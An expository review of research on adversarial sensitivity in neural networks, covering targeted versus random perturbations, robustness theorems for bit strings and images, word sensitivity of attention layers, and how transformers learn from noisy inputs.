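A linear classifier computes a score w · x from d input numbers and chooses a class by the sign of the score. A change of length r in the direction of w moves the score by r‖w‖. A random change of the same length is nearly at right angles to w when d is large, so it typically moves the score by only about r‖w‖/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a change along w moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same length. Averaging over random noise can therefore miss how much an attacker could move the score by choosing the direction.

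The same thing happens with bits. An attacker who flips only bits on the majority side needs between four and five flips on average to change the majority of a random 101-bit string, but ten random flips usually leave it unchanged.

Experiments on trained networks show a similar contrast between targeted changes to the input and random noise. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) tested vision networks that researchers use as models of the brain. In standard networks, the effect of very small targeted changes grew steeply with their size, while random noise had almost no effect. It took larger targeted changes to affect networks trained to withstand them.

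Learning to resist chosen changes may also take far more data. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model, error on random test inputs becomes low once the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension d, but low sensitivity to chosen changes can require a number proportional to d². When d is 1,000, that is about 1,000 times as many examples, ignoring constants.

### A limit for every classifier of random strings

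When inputs are uniformly random bit strings, no inductive bias can protect a classifier against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip, unless it removes nearly all of the classifier's errors. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, consider any classifier that is wrong on 1 per cent of n-bit strings. On long strings, an attacker can raise the error to 50 per cent by flipping about 1.17√n bits, and to 99 per cent by flipping about 2.34√n. For 10,000-bit strings, that is 117 and 234 flips, or about 1 and 2 per cent of the bits.

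The attacker wants to reach a string that the classifier already gets wrong, judged by the correct answer for that new string. Flipping 117 random bits wouldn't help, because the result would be another uniformly random string, and the classifier would still have a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong.

The proof considers the arrangement that makes the wrong strings hardest to reach. By a known theorem about the n-dimensional cube, this arrangement packs them around one corner. If that corner is the all-zeros string, the wrong strings are those with the fewest ones. The number of ones has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, and the lowest 1 per cent of strings lie at least 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Even then, half of all strings are within 2.33 · √n/2, or about 1.17√n, flips of an error.

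The theorem holds for classifiers of any average sensitivity. Diochnos and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover images, sounds or other practical data, which are far from uniformly random.

### How small can the change to an image be?

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested 192 networks on real and computer-generated images. They used four network designs, each with standard training and with each of three defences, on three image collections at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For each network, they looked for the smallest change that would fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

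One design combined a pretrained CLIP vision transformer with a small fully connected classifier. Without defences, it was easier to fool on photographs of vegetable seeds than any of the three undefended convolutional networks. At the highest resolution, fooling it took an average (root mean square) change of about a tenth of one brightness level, on a scale from 0 to 255. That is smaller than the step between neighbouring levels, so saving the image in an ordinary format might erase much of the change. Fooling the most robust network at that resolution, a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images, took a change about 16 times as large.

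This result shows that using a vision transformer doesn't guarantee robustness to tiny, deliberately chosen changes, even if such networks withstand random noise well. It doesn't show that transformers are generally more vulnerable than convolutional networks, because the CLIP transformer had different pretraining and stayed fixed while the convolutional networks learned the new task. When the task was to identify which image generator had produced an image, a defended CLIP network was the most robust at the highest resolution.

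Across the experiments, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks became easier to fool as resolution increased, as measured by the average squared change per pixel value. Making a network assign a particular wrong class required only slightly larger changes than causing any mistake. For the undefended CLIP network on the seed photographs, the average squared change fell by a factor of ten between the lowest and highest resolutions, but the number of pixel values rose by a factor of 39, so the total length of the change about doubled. Each pixel still needed a smaller change, which matters for whether a person would notice.

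Mathematical theorems can't yet explain these results. One well-known theorem proves that adversarial examples are unavoidable if each class of images is spread widely enough through the space of all possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With their estimates, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative. They leave open whether the vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks.

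### One word can redirect attention

Attention has a weakness of its own to chosen changes, which can also be a strength. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, define a layer's word sensitivity as the largest relative change in its output when the embedding of a single word changes:

max ‖φ(X′) − φ(X)‖ / ‖φ(X)‖.

Here φ is the layer, X is a text of n words, and X′ is the same text with one embedding changed. The change can be up to the length of the embedding itself, which is usually less than the distance between two unrelated embeddings.

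For a fully connected layer with random weights, word sensitivity is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of words in the text. One word contributes only a 1/√n share of the input's Euclidean norm, and the layer's output changes roughly in proportion to its input. In a 100-word text, the worst change to one word moves the output by about 10 per cent, up to a constant factor. To move the output by a given percentage regardless of text length, an attacker has to change a fixed share of the words.

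For a random attention layer, word sensitivity doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. Bombari and Mondelli prove this by changing one word in a way that raises the attention scores between it and many other positions. Softmax then gives the altered word nearly all the weight at a fixed share of positions, so those positions end up copying it. In their simulations with ReLU instead of softmax, word sensitivity was lower and seemed to fall with length.

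This is consistent with Hahn's result that one input bit usually has an effect of order 1/n, because that result requires bounded attention scores and the attacker here chooses a change that makes the scores large. It is also consistent with the low sensitivity that Vasudeva and colleagues measured in transformers, since random noise is unlikely to point in the direction the attacker needs.

Ignoring constants, the theorem applies only to texts of at most about d/(log d)⁴ words, where d is the embedding dimension. For BERT-Base, d is 768 and this limit is less than one word, so the evidence for texts of realistic length comes from experiments. In simulations with BERT's word embeddings, the word sensitivity of random attention stayed above 1 as the text grew. In the trained BERT model, a deliberately chosen change to one token out of about 200 strongly altered the output of the first layer,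 and the difference grew in deeper layers.

Bombari and Mondelli consider high word sensitivity desirable, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a text. For example, an instruction may ask a language model to answer "yes" if a film review is positive. Replacing "positive" with "negative" should reverse the answer, however long the review is.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that low word sensitivity can prevent learning. Their proof concerns two texts that differ in one word and have opposite labels. If a model with fixed random fully connected features gives both texts the same output before it learns the label of one, it will then give nearly the same label to the other, which is wrong. In experiments, models with random attention features sometimes got both labels right, but the changed embedding had been optimised and need not correspond to any real word.

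### In what sense are these functions smooth?

Bhattamishra and colleagues also describe sensitivity as a discrete analogue of smoothness. Gopalan and colleagues drew that analogy for maximum sensitivity, but most experiments on networks measure sensitivity averaged over inputs and random changes.

A network can be smooth in most directions and steep in a few. Average sensitivity is useful for estimating how a camera's noise affects a classifier, but a low average is little evidence that the classifier will resist an attack, which depends on the steepest direction and the distance to the nearest decision boundary. Trained transformers can therefore be fairly described as smooth only with respect to random changes in their inputs.

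### The best guess from noisy inputs

The noise discussed so far affects only the inputs to a trained network. Noise in the training inputs is a different problem because it can change which function fits the data best.

Peters and colleagues study noisy inputs using bit strings. They draw a random string x, compute its label f(x), and then flip each bit of x with probability p to get a noisy string z. The learner trains on z paired with f(x) and never sees x. Unlike with noisy labels, every label is correct for the original string. After training, they test the learner on clean strings to see whether it has learned f.

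The best predictor gives each noisy string z the label that is more likely, given the original strings that could have produced z. It can differ from f. Suppose f outputs 1 only when three bits are all 1, and the flip rate is 25 per cent. When the learner sees 111, the original was also 111 with probability 0.75³, or about 42 per cent, so 0 is the better guess. The other noisy strings are even less likely to have come from 111, so the best predictor always outputs 0. Its average sensitivity is 0, compared with 0.75 for f, and it is wrong on one of the eight clean strings.

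In general, the best predictor is a smoothed version of f. It averages f over the possible original inputs and takes the sign of the result. If each bit is flipped with probability p, the averaging multiplies the Fourier coefficient on each parity of k bits by (1 − 2p)^k. At a 10 per cent flip rate, the coefficient on a single bit keeps 80 per cent of its size, and the coefficient on a parity of five bits keeps 33 per cent.

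For a random function on many bits, Peters and colleagues show that the best predictor has an average sensitivity of approximately

(n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) ).

This is about 0.43n at a 10 per cent flip rate, 0.34n at 20 per cent and 0.24n at 30 per cent, compared with 0.5n for the random function itself.

The formula holds only for large n. When only a few bits are relevant, a low flip rate does not change the best guess, which is always f(z) if the chance that none of the k relevant bits flipped is above one half. For seven relevant bits, this is true up to a flip rate of 9.4 per cent.

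For some functions, including parity and the majority of an odd number of bits, the best prediction of the function's value on the original input is its value on the noisy input, at any flip rate p below one half. The parity of k bits stays the same when an even number of them flip, which has probability (1 + (1 − 2p)^k)/2, and this is always more than one half.

Some rare functions also have a best predictor that is more sensitive than the function itself. Peters and colleagues found one on six bits, at a 40 per cent flip rate, but none among several million random functions.

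### What do networks learn from noisy inputs?

Peters and colleagues first tried functions that remain the best predictors of their own labels when the inputs are noisy. They trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level, varying the settings. When the label was the majority of a few hidden bits, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM at modest noise levels. When it was the parity of 4 hidden bits out of 20, the two architectures succeeded about equally often without noise, but only transformers could learn from noisy inputs.

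Transformers usually failed on other functions. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random functions of ten-bit strings, most of which depended on five to seven of the bits, and used flip rates from 0 to 30 per cent. Each transformer trained on 5,000 noisy examples. The transformers were close to the best possible accuracy on new noisy strings, but they got the clean strings right only when f and the best predictor had similar sensitivity and similar error on noisy strings. In every case, f was at least as sensitive as the best predictor.

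These failures can occur without a bias towards low sensitivity. The learners are trained to be accurate on noisy inputs, so any that succeed will learn the best predictor for those inputs instead of f. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The more the two functions differed in sensitivity, the more they usually differed in error.

### A function designed as a trap

To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues looked for a function that is more sensitive than its best predictor but has nearly the same error on noisy strings. Their function depends on eight hidden bits out of 14 and outputs 1 only when three or four of those eight are ones. The flip rate is 20 per cent.

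We can work out by hand that the best predictor outputs 1 when the noisy string has two, three or four ones among its eight bits. If the noisy string has two ones, the original had three or four with probability 0.518, so 1 is narrowly the better guess.

| | True function | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 when the number of ones is | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |
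| Accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean strings | 100% | 89% |

Transformers trained on 10,000 noisy examples moved towards the best predictor, but a few runs came much closer to the true function. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training examples.

The two functions fit the data almost equally well, so inductive bias could plausibly determine which one the model learns. Only about 1,100 of the 10,000 examples have two ones among the relevant bits, and random variation in their labels is almost as large as the difference between 0.518 and 0.5.

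But a transformer with no sensitivity bias could produce the same result. Cross-entropy loss trains a network to estimate the probability of each label, and an accurate estimate for strings with two ones is 0.518. A network that learned the true function would give an estimate that is slightly too low. A stronger test would use one of the rare functions whose best predictor is more sensitive than the function itself. If transformers then learned the less sensitive true function, a low-sensitivity bias would be the better explanation.

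### Rewarding sensitivity

Peters and colleagues also tried to push transformers out of the trap by adding a term to the loss:

−λ · as(g),

where g is the function that the network currently computes and λ sets the strength of the term. The abstract describes this as a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions, while the main text describes it as a penalty on low-sensitivity ones. The main text is right. Training makes the loss as small as possible, and because of the minus sign, higher sensitivity lowers the loss.

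With this reward, transformers could learn the true function, but only for a narrow range of λ. So the architecture can learn the function from these data, and changing its sensitivity bias can change the result. The reward is not yet a practical remedy, because someone with only noisy data could not know in advance that the true function was more sensitive than the trap, or check each λ against clean data, as the researchers did.

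The reward didn't help when the best predictor was clearly more accurate than the true function on noisy inputs. In one experiment, the true function output 1 when at least two of four hidden bits were 1, and the flip rate was 32 per cent. The best predictor at that rate outputs 0 only when all four bits are 0. It has an average sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the true function, and is about two percentage points more accurate on noisy strings. No transformer or LSTM came close to learning the true function, and the transformers' usual advantage over LSTMs almost disappeared.

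Peters and colleagues suggest that language models may have similar trouble learning arithmetic from text that contains errors, but their experiments are very different from that setting. The mismatch between f and its best predictor occurs only when noise is fairly high, and real errors may not be independent. Correlated errors can favour sensitive functions. For example, if noise always flips bits in pairs, it can change the first bit but never the parity of the whole string.

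### Noisy parities and fully connected networks

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, October 2026) compares transformers with fully connected networks instead of LSTMs. Paren trained both on the parity of half the bits in a string, with up to 40 per cent of the labels wrong. Paren calls these "noisy features", but the noise changes the output of the parity, not the input bits.

For parity, input noise is equivalent to label noise. Flipping an odd number of the relevant bits has the same effect as flipping the label, so a 10 per cent flip rate on four relevant bits is equivalent to about 30 per cent wrong labels. The equivalent rate rises with the number of relevant bits, reaching about 42 per cent for eight. Most other functions have no such equivalence, so good results on noisy parities are weak evidence about learning from noisy inputs in general.

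Paren found that transformers handled the noise better, while fully connected networks often memorised wrong labels. With correct labels, fully connected networks were better at learning large parities when they had more data. In 10,000 training steps, they reliably learned from strings of up to 16 bits with 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits with 80,000. Transformers also reached 16 bits with 8,000 examples, but did worse with more examples and the same number of steps, failing even to fit the training data. They could learn from strings of up to 20 bits when the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of examples.

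Paren attributes both the tolerance of noise and the difficulty with large parities to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks and, unlike them, trained with dropout and a penalty on large weights, both of which discourage memorisation. Larger parities are also harder for reasons besides sensitivity. Going from 16 bits to 22 raises the average sensitivity only from 8 to 11, but increases the number of possible subsets from 12,870 to 705,432.
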